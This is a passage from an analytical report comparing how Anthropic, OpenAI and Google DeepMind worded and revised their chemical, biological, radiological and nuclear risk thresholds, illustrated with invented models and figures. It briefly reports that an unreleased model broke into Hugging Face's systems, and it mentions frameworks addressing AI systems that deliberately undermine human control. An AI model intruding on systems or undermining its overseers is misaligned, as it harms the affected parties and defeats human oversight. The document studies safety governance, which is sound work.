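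The changelog's only explanation for the May change is that Anthropic revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". It does not identify the threat model or explain how the February wording failed to track it. Anthropic was much more specific about its threshold for automating AI research in the changelog for version 3.4. It explained that a case where AI tools greatly speed up progress, but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace the same, would not count, because the trend might well continue without accelerating. A similar sentence about CB-2 could have settled whether Anthropic meant to exclude models that merely make experts faster.

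Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published two days after version 3.3 took effect, prints the old and new wordings side by side and describes the new one as "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists the change as an "updated threshold", and the company has also described it as a revision.

California's SB 53 requires a justification for material modifications. Anthropic says it handles laws with their own definitions of catastrophic risk, including SB 53, in separate compliance frameworks, so the requirement may not apply to this edit. If it did, someone would have to decide whether a phrase about tracking the threat model is a justification.

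### Did the bar rise?

Outsiders cannot observe what Anthropic intended in February, but they can check whether the two wordings cover the same models. The models in this table are invented.

| What the model does for a well-resourced team | February wording | May wording |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the specialist throughout, for a weapon far worse than COVID-19 | Crosses | Crosses |
| Replaces the specialist throughout, for a weapon about as bad as COVID-19 | Does not cross | Crosses |
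| Halves the time that the team's own specialists need, for a weapon far worse than COVID-19 | Probably crosses | Does not cross |
| Replaces the specialist in designing such a weapon, but not in making or releasing it | Arguably crosses | Probably does not cross |

The May wording and the earlier one overlap, but each covers some models that the other leaves out. A model that could replace the specialist for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 counts only under the May wording (second row), so some reviewers overstated the change when they described that wording as strictly harder to meet.

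Which of these models is likely to come first matters more, and the likely order suggests that the rewrite raised the threshold in practice. A general-purpose model will probably speed up specialists before it can replace them. Anthropic already has concerns about this kind of model, which is in the third row. In the Opus 4.8 card, it wrote that the model may save even experts substantial time, and that it was uncertain how far the model might accelerate weapons development by actors who already have expertise. Such a model would meet the February wording first, unless the severity condition excluded it. That is unlikely, because a model that is broadly useful to biologists would probably not help only with the milder weapons. The relaxed severity standard makes a difference only once a model can replace the specialist, and by then the model may soon be able to do the same for a worse weapon.

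Anthropic defends the rewrite by saying that its earlier arguments for why a model did not cross the old threshold would also show that the model does not cross the new one. But that is what one would expect if the threshold had risen, since a model that falls short of a lower threshold also falls short of a higher one. To show that the threshold had stayed the same, Anthropic would need the converse, that a model below the new threshold is also below the old one, and it did not claim this in the card. Even the claim it did make has an exception, because an argument that a model could help only with weapons on the scale of COVID-19 would have been enough to show that it was below the threshold in February but not in May.

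The best evidence for Anthropic's side is its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and more capable model, under the February wording. Anthropic said the model fell short of the threshold because it was limited in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and deciding which hypotheses to pursue. These are among the main abilities a team would want from a leading specialist. Anthropic seems to have been applying something like the specialist test before writing it down, so "clarification of the intent" may be an honest description. But the public had only the wording to go on. When a company replaces a broad published standard with the narrower one it had in mind, outsiders can hold it to less than before, even if its staff work the same way.

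The dispute has little effect on Opus 4.8. One objection is that a model below the new threshold may still have reached the old one. That is true in general, but Anthropic considered Opus 4.8 comparable to or somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview on chemical and biological risks. If that is right, and Anthropic was also right that Mythos Preview was below the old threshold, then so was Opus 4.8. Anthropic based the comparison only on automated tests, without expert red-teaming or trials with human participants. Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two of the tests, but Anthropic judged that neither result indicated a material increase in uplift.

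A deeper objection is that scarce expertise may not be the main barrier. A well-funded state operation might succeed with competent virologists who are not among the world's best, and any team also has to obtain materials, master laboratory techniques and avoid discovery. In the same card, Anthropic described the processes it evaluates as prone to failure and often full of bottlenecks, and it listed hands-on laboratory knowledge and acquisition among the factors that are hard to quantify. A model that eased several of these bottlenecks could make an attack much more likely without replacing a specialist. Oddly, the definition also leaves out projects that a team could complete without a star scientist, because they do not "otherwise require" one. A model could help enormously with such a project and still not cross CB-2.

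One advantage of the new wording is that it gives evaluators something to compare a model with. A test can show whether a model performs as well as a skilled person, whereas "significant help" has no natural unit. Anthropic already uses such a task from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, in which models analyse and design RNA sequences. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Anthropic calls the task an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient". The human participants had no more than two to three hours, while the threshold concerns an entire weapons project. They are also not the few hundred specialists in the definition, who would be much harder to recruit.

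Anthropic could have kept both this advantage and the broader coverage by defining CB-2 so that a model could cross it either by substituting for a specialist or by greatly accelerating teams that already have specialists. CBRN-4 covered both kinds of help, though only for state programs.

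## How did OpenAI redraw the line between novices and experts?

Anthropic needed several revisions to arrive at one threshold for novices and another for skilled teams. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, already covered both groups but mixed them across its levels. Experts appeared at three levels, and people with little or no training at two. OpenAI separated the groups in April 2025. Its lower threshold, High, now covers models that help novices make a known weapon. Its upper threshold, Critical, covers models that help experts make a highly dangerous new one or that can do the work alone. OpenAI explained many of the April changes, but not why helping experts no longer puts a model at the lower threshold.

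### The scale of 2023

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in several areas, including CBRN. It printed a rationale beside each definition, explaining why it placed each actor at that level.

A model rated Low was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. It reached Medium if it gave experts in relevant fields "meaningfully improved assistance" in creating a known CBRN threat, for example by supplying practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. OpenAI considered the risk at Medium limited because experts "already have significant domain expertise and reputation". Expertise limits the risk because the model adds little to what experts already know, which is also one of the reasons Gupta and colleagues gave for leaving skilled people out of their study. Reputation presumably limits it because experts have careers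 to lose, which would deter most of them but not someone who had already decided on an attack.

A model reached the High threshold if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat, even a weak one, or if it meaningfully helped "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a CBRN threat. OpenAI argued that a weak novel threat would be a leading indicator of catastrophic ones, against which defences such as vaccines are poor or don't exist. OpenAI's example of basic training was an introductory undergraduate biology course, far less than the STEM degree in Anthropic's 2024 definition and close to the single college course that the Amazon study required. OpenAI wrote that such a large increase in accessibility would call for "drastic action", especially for biological and chemical weapons, because their materials are easier to obtain.

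A model could reach Critical in any of three ways. It could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new agent in the most serious class defined by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). OpenAI thought such a threat could kill millions. The model could also help "anyone", trained or not, to create a known threat. Or, once connected to tools and equipment, it could carry out the whole process of making a regulated or novel threat without human help, which would allow attacks on an unprecedented scale.

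OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and could keep developing one only if it scored High or lower. For CBRN, the Medium limit meant OpenAI would accept a released model that gave experts some help with known weapons. A model that scored High before safeguards also needed stronger security against theft.

OpenAI called the levels "speculative" and expected to refine them. Its sample scorecard, which contained placeholders instead of results, suggests that it planned to give the same written task both to professionals with doctorates and to undergraduates with some biology coursework. They would use either a search engine alone or a search engine and GPT.

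### What version 2 kept, moved and dropped

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, classifies a model as High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". The assistance is measured against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI describes the danger as more likely and more frequent terrorist attacks by non-state actors using known threats.

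A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, again with the CDC's most serious class as the example. It also reaches the threshold if it can complete the full process of creating a regulated or novel biological threat without human involvement.

| Kind of help | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with a known threat | Medium | No level |
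| Experts with a novel but weak threat | High | No level |
| Experts with a highly dangerous novel threat | Critical | Critical |
| People with basic training or a basic technical background, with a known threat | High | High |
| Anyone at all, with a known threat | Critical | High, by implication |
| The model does the whole job itself | Critical for any CBRN threat | Critical for biological threats |
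| Help with nuclear or radiological threats | Same scale as the rest | No High or Critical level |

Version 2 leaves out the clause about "anyone", an omission that is easy to miss. A model that can guide a person with no training can surely guide a novice too, so it still reaches High. In 2023, the same model would have been Critical, and OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk before improving the model's capabilities further. Under version 2, OpenAI may keep improving the model, and may release it once it has High safeguards.

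Safeguards that are adequate when a model can guide only people with a relevant background may be inadequate when it can guide anyone, even if filters that stop a novice also stop someone who knows less. There are many more people without training, and no filter is perfect. Suppose, using invented figures, that one person in a million wants to carry out an attack, that safeguards stop 99.9 percent of those people, and that the model can guide everyone it doesn't refuse. If 20 million people have a relevant background, there are 20 would-be attackers, and the expected number who get through is 0.02. If the model can guide any of 5 billion adults, there are 5,000 would-be attackers, and about five get through. The 2023 scale put these two cases at different levels.

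The new description of a novice is also vaguer, since OpenAI dropped the example of an introductory course. A "basic relevant technical background" might still mean that level of training, or it might mean something closer to a degree. If it means more training, a model can reach the threshold more easily, because a better-prepared person needs less help from it.

The fixed baseline makes High easier to reach because it excludes ChatGPT and everything since. The beta instead compared models with existing resources such as search engines, which have since begun to include AI. OpenAI may still adjust its safeguard requirements if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce it. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than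 the rival's.

The Critical threshold now covers fewer chemical threats. A model that could make a chemical weapon without human help met the 2023 definition but does not meet the 2025 clause on automation. It would probably still reach High, since a novice could let it do the work. OpenAI said it would prioritize biological evaluations because biological threats are potentially more severe, and would use them as indicators for the whole category. That explains why it focuses its testing on biology, but it is a weaker reason for removing chemical weapons from the automation clause. Relying on biological evaluations is also risky if a model turns out to be better at chemistry than at biology.

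### What happens to a model that helps experts

The invented models from earlier show the effect of changing where experts fall in the thresholds. Tutor, which can guide beginners through a long procedure, reaches High under both versions. Aide, which saves trained people time on known weapons, was Medium in 2023 and now has no level. Its required safeguards haven't changed, because Medium never triggered any, but OpenAI no longer has a category for reporting such a model.

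The classification of Designer, which proposes new agents, changes the most. In 2023, it would have reached High as soon as an expert could use it to develop any novel threat. Under version 2, it has no level until the threat is highly dangerous. It then becomes Critical, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model that gradually improves at design would go from no restrictions to the most severe ones, without the intermediate stage that OpenAI had once valued as a warning.

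OpenAI's wording also leaves open whether Designer counts. Its thresholds specify skill but not money, staff or equipment, and they refer to "an expert" in the singular. Designer is useful only to teams that can test its proposals, so an evaluator would conclude that it enables nothing if they assumed the expert worked alone, but that it does enable the expert if they assumed a funded laboratory. Neither version of OpenAI's CBRN thresholds mentions state programs, although the experts those programs employ would count.

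The missing stage may rarely matter in practice, because models other than specialised scientific ones will probably help novices with known weapons before the design ability appears. OpenAI would then already have High safeguards when it did. But those safeguards might not work against experts. Version 2 requires High safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk associated with the threshold, and OpenAI defines that risk as attacks by non-state actors with known threats. Filters could meet this standard and still let through a trained biologist's questions about novel agents.

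OpenAI was still concerned about experts at capability levels below Critical. In *Risky Business*, the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that when OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, it listed teaching beginners and making experts' work easier as the two main routes to misuse. Only the first corresponds to the High threshold.

### The reasons on record

OpenAI gave four general reasons for version 2. Stronger models would need safeguards that take more planning, more frequent releases required tests that it could run quickly, the growing number of developers made it important to share its thinking, and experience had clarified how to set priorities. It also wrote that it was "on the cusp of systems that can do new science". OpenAI did not connect this prospect to its choice of threat actor, though it might be expected to make a company more attentive to experts with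 novel ideas.

OpenAI said it removed the Medium level, together with Low, because neither was "operationally involved" in its work. Although reaching Medium triggered nothing, it was the highest level at which a model could be released, so its definition, which concerned experts, set the standard that a safeguarded model had to meet. Version 2 has no such reference point and requires OpenAI only to minimise the risk sufficiently.

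OpenAI's old release limit applied to a model's risk score after safeguards, so the company could already have released a High model if filters or restricted access brought the score down to Medium. The new rule therefore changed less than Fortune (2025) suggested when it presented the rule as a departure from a promise not to release anything above medium risk.

The bigger change was in how OpenAI checks safeguards. Under the beta, it would repeat the capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, an approach it now calls flawed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post by the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, explains that safeguards usually work when someone simply asks a dangerous question, but this is little evidence that they would stop an attacker who knows how to get around them. The post also objects that version 2 doesn't specify how much assurance is enough.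 Both points seem right. The old test was a bad way to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable, but when OpenAI dropped it, it also lost a fairly clear description of what counted as acceptable.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, regretted the loss of the lower levels for another reason: the full scale had helped him compare models and ask how dangerous Medium really was. He granted that the lower levels might have no function, since any decent model would by then be at least Medium and everyone had accepted the release of Medium models. But for CBRN, asking how dangerous Medium is amounts to asking how much help for experts is too much, and OpenAI no longer has to answer that question.

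OpenAI gave its fullest explanation for moving nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "Research Categories", which need further study before they can have thresholds. It argued that the expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is extensive and classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. Mowshowitz accepted the move as sensible prioritisation, and AI Lab Watch had no opinion on it.

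The argument is persuasive for nuclear weapons but doesn't easily apply to radiological ones, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so need neither fissile material nor a warhead design. OpenAI gave radiological risks less attention because it thought nuclear risks were probably much more severe. Even so, it said far more than Anthropic did when Anthropic dropped the same two categories in 2026. OpenAI also still planned to strengthen safeguards, in consultation with the US government, if a model could meaningfully help create either kind of threat.

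None of the twelve entries in version 2's change log (Appendix A) concerns the actors in the biological and chemical thresholds. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), doesn't explain them either. Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the appendix because it is incomplete, and this omission supports his warning. OpenAI called the entries "key changes" and did not claim to list everything, but a change in whose misuse counts is at least as important as some of the changes it listed, such as giving lower priority to safety drills.

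Two other parts of the document suggest a possible rationale. OpenAI now defines High as a significant increase in existing risks, and Critical as a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector". If existing risks means known weapons and new ones means novel weapons, then helping experts with novel threats no longer belongs at High, and helping "anyone" with a known threat no longer belongs at Critical. This leaves unclear where a novel threat belongs if it isn't dangerous enough for Critical. It also doesn't explain why helping experts with known weapons shouldn't count at High, since that increases an existing risk too.

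OpenAI's five criteria for deciding which categories of risk to track might fill these gaps. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would exclude a weak novel threat. Net new means that the outcome could not be achieved with existing tools, such as those of 2021, including "by that threat actor". Helping an expert make a known weapon that they could already make in 2021 would therefore not count as net new.

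This is probably close to what OpenAI had in mind, but it is incomplete. The criterion also mentions scale and cost, so a model that let an expert produce far more of a known agent, or produce it far more cheaply, would create something net new. In 2023, OpenAI included weak novel threats because they would give warning of worse ones, not because they were severe, and the criteria don't address that reason. The criteria also apply to whole categories of risk, so OpenAI would still have to explain how it derived particular thresholds from them.

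OpenAI may well have a fuller explanation in its files, because the procedure in its beta framework, if followed, would have produced a written case for moving the experts. Any team that wanted to change the framework had to submit the new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it. The case then went to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of senior staff, and on to the company's leadership. OpenAI promised to show these records to its board and, with redactions, to its employees, but not to the public.

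Mowshowitz wrote that the chemical and biological thresholds "have been strengthened" and now made more sense. The second claim is fair, because two definitions that each cover one kind of weapon are easier to follow than a list of alternatives. Whether the thresholds are stronger depends on the model being assessed. The 2021 baseline covers some models that the beta might have missed, but the changes to the expert clauses all either exclude models or leave coverage unchanged.

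### How many novices?

Even with a single actor, the High threshold doesn't specify what share of novices a model must enable to create a weapon. AI Lab Watch pointed out that it could be 0.01 percent or all of them. Suppose 1,000 novices try over a decade. If all succeed, there are 1,000 attacks. If 0.01 percent succeed, the expected number is 0.1, or one attack per century on average.

OpenAI's wording can be read in more than one way. The threshold covers assistance that "enables them" to create a threat, which suggests that a typical novice should succeed. The accompanying description of the risk concerns the likelihood and frequency of attacks, and frequency can rise sharply while nearly every novice still fails. If the success rate rose from 0.001 to 0.01 percent, attacks would become ten times as common, although 9,999 novices out of 10,000 would still fail. The second reading better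 fits the framework's purpose of preventing severe harm, but it makes the threshold harder to test, because no experiment with a few hundred participants could detect a change that small.

AI Lab Watch was less worried about the ambiguity than one might expect from these figures. It considered biological and chemical misuse relatively low-stakes for models that a company offers only through its own servers, because small incidents would probably come first and the company could then withdraw the model. This is reasonable for many chemical attacks but much less so for a contagious agent, because the first successful attack could also be the worst.

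OpenAI later gave a partial answer in a document written for regulators, which includes examples of what a High model does. Such a model provides information that is accurate and detailed, resembles what a subject expert would say in person, would be hard for a non-specialist to find online or in manuals, and allows successful troubleshooting. Evaluators can check these qualities without estimating how many people would succeed with the model's help. In the same document, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. This caution makes the exact fraction of people who would succeed less important near the threshold, although evaluators still need some idea of what they are trying to rule out.

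### The same thresholds in 2026

That document is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the requirements of California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks. The new framework sorts CBRN capabilities into three tiers. Tier 2 repeats the High threshold of 2025 and Tier 3 repeats the Critical one, so the definitions of novices and experts in those thresholds did not change.

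Tier 1 is new, and it covers experts again after the removal of the Medium level had left them out. It includes models that offer little more than public information, and also a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts", so it in effect merges the beta's Low and Medium levels. The word "minor" may apply only to the uplift, in which case a model that greatly lowered the barriers for experts with known weapons would still be in the bottom tier. If "minor" applies to both, such a model has no tier, because Tier 2 is about novices and Tier 3 is about highly dangerous novel threats or full automation. The first reading avoids this gap, but it puts a model that might greatly help a trained terrorist in the same tier as one no better than a search engine.

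OpenAI's new framework describes CBRN risk more broadly in general than in its tiers. Like the EU's Code, the general description refers to "malicious actors" regardless of skill. It also includes nuclear and radiological attacks, while Tier 2 mentions only biological and chemical threats. For nuclear and radiological attacks, OpenAI repeats its 2025 explanation and promises further research. The minimum harm is also far lower than in the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm, because OpenAI follows SB 53 in counting incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither version of the novice threshold includes a number of casualties, so the same sentence could cover a much smaller weapon in the new framework than in the Preparedness Framework.

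In line with SB 53, OpenAI promises to publish and justify material updates to its new legal framework within 30 days. The promise does not cover the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could in principle redefine "novice" there without giving a public reason. But because OpenAI copied the thresholds into the legal framework, it would then have to update the definition there too or work with two different ones.

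OpenAI may soon face that choice. On August 18, 2026, it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The immediate causes were in cybersecurity. An upcoming model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold there, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios noted that most of the framework dates from 2023. In biology, this is truer of the expert threshold than of the novice threshold, because OpenAI has hardly reworded the expert threshold since the beta.

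The announcement did not change any threshold by itself. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, still used the cybersecurity wording of version 2. On September 1, *Path to Astra* declared that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 framework as the one in force. OpenAI had written in that framework that it expected to update its rules before any model became Critical, but Astra reached that level while the rewrite was still under way. For biological and chemical weapons, version 2 likewise leaves the safeguards for a Critical model to a later update.

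## Why did Google DeepMind define actors by resources instead of skill?

Google DeepMind started in 2024 with much the same division that OpenAI adopted in 2025. It had one level for amateurs and known threats and another for experts and novel ones. Less than nine months later it merged the two into a single level for a "low-resourced actor", and it has defined the actor by resources ever since. It has never published a reason, but the most likely one is that in the same revision it began to recommend how well companies should guard model weights. How much protection the weights need depends on an attacker's resources rather than their training in biology.

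### Amateurs and experts in version 1.0

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) set out the company's first Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels of ability at which a model may pose heightened risk unless the company adds protections. Two concerned biology. A model reached the amateur level if it could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats, increasing their ability to cause severe harm "compared to other means". It reached the expert level if it could significantly enable an expert, "PhD or above", to develop novel threats that could cause a high-severity incident.

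Google DeepMind reasoned that many known threats are out of amateurs' reach because amateurs don't know which agents are harmful or how to obtain and use them, and that a model could fill those gaps. Its rationale for experts was that very few biological agents can do exceptional harm, so discovering another, or enhancing an existing one, would raise the chance of a very severe "attack or accident". The mention of accidents is unusual, and it means that a well-meaning researcher whose new agent escaped from the laboratory would also be a concern.

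Neither of Google DeepMind's levels covered helping experts make known weapons, which OpenAI rated Medium at the time. Google DeepMind had no level for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, although it was already testing for them and considering adding them. It expected to add more levels over time, including higher ones.

### One low-resourced actor

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) replaced both biological levels with a single level, "CBRN uplift 1", which also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached this level if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. Dual-use protocols are laboratory procedures with both legitimate and harmful uses.

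Skill and resources often go together, but not always. A microbiologist with a doctorate and no money was an expert under version 1.0 and is a low-resourced actor under version 2.0. Version 2.0 presumably excludes a rich group without a scientist, which version 1.0 treated as an amateur. The new wording could cover a lone expert working on a novel agent, because it is not limited to known weapons. It no longer covers an expert with a well-equipped laboratory, who is most able to turn a new design into a weapon.

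The invented models from earlier show that the merger added some coverage and removed some.

| Invented model | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor (guides beginners and lone experts) | Crosses the amateur level | Crosses | Crosses, if the expected harm is severe enough |
| Aide (saves trained people time on known weapons) | Crosses neither level | Arguably crosses, because a lone expert may have few resources | Depends on the scenarios and the expected harm |
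| Designer (proposes new agents to teams that can test them) | Crosses the expert level | Does not cross | Probably does not cross, unless a "medium resourced" team can test its proposals |

Google DeepMind did not say how much money, how many people or what equipment a "low-resourced" actor has, or whether knowledge counts as a resource. If it does, someone with a doctorate is not low-resourced, and the low-resourced actor is close to Anthropic's and OpenAI's novice. The Frontier Model Forum may have read the term that way, since its brief described "non-expert uplift" as an emerging consensus even though Google DeepMind had already removed "non-expert" from its framework.

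Dropping the expert level set Google DeepMind apart from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic added its threshold for state programs the following month, and in April OpenAI kept its Critical threshold for experts developing novel weapons. Google DeepMind still calls its CBRN threshold "level 1" but has not added a level 2.

In its announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind listed three main changes: security recommendations for each CCL, a more consistent procedure for safeguards on released models, and an approach to AI systems that deliberately undermine human control. It did not mention the merger. In the framework itself, it wrote only that it had updated its levels and "underlying threat models".

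### Scenarios in place of a task

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), a model reaches the CBRN level if it gives uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" in certain "reference scenarios", resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company changed the actor, the task and the measure of harm at once, so it is hard to tell whether the threshold rose or fell.

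Adding medium-resourced actors seems to broaden the threshold, because a group that can rent a laboratory and hire a technician can use advice that someone working in a garage could not. But the wording leaves unclear whether a model must help actors across the whole range or only some of them. If it must help all of them, widening the range makes the threshold harder to reach.

The reference scenarios replaced the laboratory protocols of version 2.0. This could also broaden the threshold, because a scenario can include planning, acquiring materials or releasing an agent. Google DeepMind explained in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that it identified scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgment. It then estimated the harm in each to decide which to prioritize, but warned that such estimates are highly uncertain because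 there is little historical or empirical data.

Google DeepMind has not published the scenarios. There is a good argument for secrecy, since a list of attacks ranked by expected harm would help an attacker. But the scenarios probably contain much of the definition of the actor, because judging whether a model helps in a scenario requires knowing what the people in it can already do. In the tests on Gemini 3 Pro, the company had experts look for uplift to "specified actors", and outside evaluators reported separately on technically trained and less trained users. Skill therefore still matters in the evaluations, even though it is no longer part of the public threshold. The company can also change what the threshold covers by adding or dropping a scenario, without editing the framework.

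The third change, to expected harm, brings in facts that have nothing to do with the model. In simplified form:

additional expected harm = number of groups that try × increase in each group's chance of success × harm if one succeeds

Suppose 50 groups try over a decade, a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, and each success kills 100,000 people (all invented figures). The model then adds 50 × 0.004 × 100,000, or 20,000, expected deaths. If only five groups try, it adds 2,000. Version 2.0, which was based on an actor's ability, would have treated these cases alike because the model is equally capable in both. Version 3.0 might not, depending on where "severe scale" begins, and Google DeepMind gives no figure. It is also unclear whether the expected harm must be severe or only the attack itself. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of an attack that kills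 a million people adds only one expected death.

This change moves the threshold closer to the limits on estimated risk that the Frontier Model Forum had listed as an alternative to capability thresholds. Google DeepMind presented it as an improvement on assessing "model capability in isolation" and called the new framework better calibrated to real-world harm. The company had deliberately chosen conservative levels in version 2.0 and admitted that it was unclear how far they would translate into harm. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, the announcement of version 3.0, that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance.

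These reasons support measuring harm differently, but they don't explain the choice of actor. If anything, they count against limiting the actor by resources. A company that wants to estimate all the harm its model might add doesn't need to leave out well-funded groups, whose attacks might be rarer but worse.

In a footnote, Google DeepMind defines the baseline as a world "without generative AI". As with OpenAI's 2021 baseline, the company cannot conclude that a model falls short of the level because a rival's is just as helpful. But when it decides whether a model that has reached the level is safe enough to release, it may consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, in which case its own release would add little risk. The race to the bottom that Anthropic wanted to avoid in 2023 could therefore still weaken the safeguards, though it would not change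 the finding that a model needs them.

### Less harm, the same actor

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 17, 2026) kept the CBRN level unchanged and added a lower one, called a Tracked Capability Level (TCL). A model reaches the TCL if the uplift it gives low to medium resourced actors in reference scenarios creates a "material risk" of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". In a note added to the September announcement, the company said tracked levels should help it "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner".

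A GovAI researcher, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new level, the TCL, but objected that it differs from the CCL only in the words "significant" and "severe", which the company doesn't explain. The objection is sound, but the CCL also concerns additional expected harm, while the TCL concerns a material risk of an attack. A model that made a small attack quite likely could therefore reach the TCL without adding much expected harm. Without a figure for either level, outsiders can't tell where most attacks would fall. A chemical attack that killed 60 people would exceed the casualty figure in California's SB 53, but Google DeepMind might count it as significant rather than severe.

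Much of the process is the same for TCLs and CCLs. Google DeepMind develops safeguards, tests how well they hold up, and assesses the remaining risk, which an internal governance body must accept before a general release. For a CCL, the company must also produce a safety case, a structured argument, open to assessment by others, that the severe risks are now acceptable. A TCL doesn't require a safety case. It also has no recommended security level, so the company only has to judge that its security is adequate. The company's plan to inform governments about unmitigated risks to public safety applies only to CCLs. So do alert thresholds, which indicate that a model may reach a CCL before its next full assessment.

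The TCL is useful for chemical and radiological weapons, which may kill many people but far fewer than a pandemic would. It does not restore the expert level of 2024. A model that helps only a well-resourced team falls outside both levels, however many people the team's weapon could kill.

### Who might steal the weights?

Google DeepMind uses the actor in its CBRN threshold to decide how well companies should protect a model that reaches the threshold. It rates that protection on RAND's five-level scale for the security of model weights. The table shows how the argument developed.

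| Version | Actor | Argument about theft | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Non-experts, and experts with a PhD or above | None | None assigned |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Low-resourced | Such actors are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft | RAND level 2 |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Low to medium resourced | Such actors are unlikely to pose a substantial threat at the level of RAND's OC3 groups | RAND level 2 |
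| 3.1 (April 2026) | Low to medium resourced | The same | Level 2+ |

OC3 is RAND's term for a class of attackers that includes cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Once Google DeepMind included medium-resourced actors in its definition, it could no longer so easily rule them out as potential thieves, so it made the narrower claim that they were not in OC3. It left the recommended security unchanged.

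The argument for level 2 works only if the people who steal a model are also the people who use it to make a weapon. Google DeepMind warned that a "leak" of the weights could be highly damaging, and in a leak these are different people. A criminal group might steal the weights to sell them, or threaten to publish them unless the company pays. An employee might release them out of conviction. A state might want the model for cyberattacks. The company acknowledges in its cybersecurity threshold that well-resourced states might be interested in a model that greatly assists such attacks, and the same model could also be able to help someone make a weapon. After any of these thefts, an actor who could never have broken into Google might get a copy.

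Suppose that low and medium resourced actors have a 0.1 percent chance of stealing the weights in a given year. Criminal groups have a 1 percent chance and would sell or publish them half the time, insiders have a 0.5 percent chance and would do so 40 percent of the time, and states have a 2 percent chance but would let them spread only 5 percent of the time. These indirect routes add 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 percentage points, or 0.8 in total. On these invented figures, Google DeepMind is right that the actors in its threshold are unlikely to steal the weights themselves, but its argument covers only a ninth of the risk that they get the model.

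Version 3.1 deals with much of this problem. Level 2+ starts from RAND level 2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced outsiders who don't work for a state. Google DeepMind's examples include a dedicated team for insider threats, identity checks for staff with sensitive access, and exercises that simulate well-resourced attackers. Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction a year earlier by excluding more insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 security. Theft by states remains a gap, but a state has reasons to keep a stolen model to itself, and preventing such theft would cost far more.

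Google DeepMind didn't revise its argument to match the new recommendation. It still says, in nearly the same words, that the actors who gain most are unlikely to be OC3-type thieves. That argument alone would make the extra protection in level 2+ unnecessary. The recommendation is sensible because other people might steal the model, and the company should have given that reason.

It is unclear how much the new level adds in practice. Google DeepMind lists background checks among the possible additional measures, but elsewhere in the same document it describes them as an existing control. That description appears where it concludes that it needs no extra safeguards against employees misusing a model inside the company, which is a separate problem from employees stealing one. The GovAI researcher overstated the company's position by writing that it "commits to" level 2+. Google DeepMind recommends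 the level to the whole industry but may accept less for its own model. It could do so if it judges existing security adequate, for instance because it matches the protection on similar models, or if it thinks the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

Level 2+ may not be high by the company's earlier standards. The first step above ordinary industry practice on version 1.0's security scale corresponded roughly to RAND level 3. The company hadn't yet assigned steps to particular CCLs, and it was citing an earlier RAND paper, so version 2.0 didn't formally lower a requirement. Still, someone reading the framework in 2024 might have expected a model that enables biological attacks to get more than level 2 security.

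### A guess at the reason

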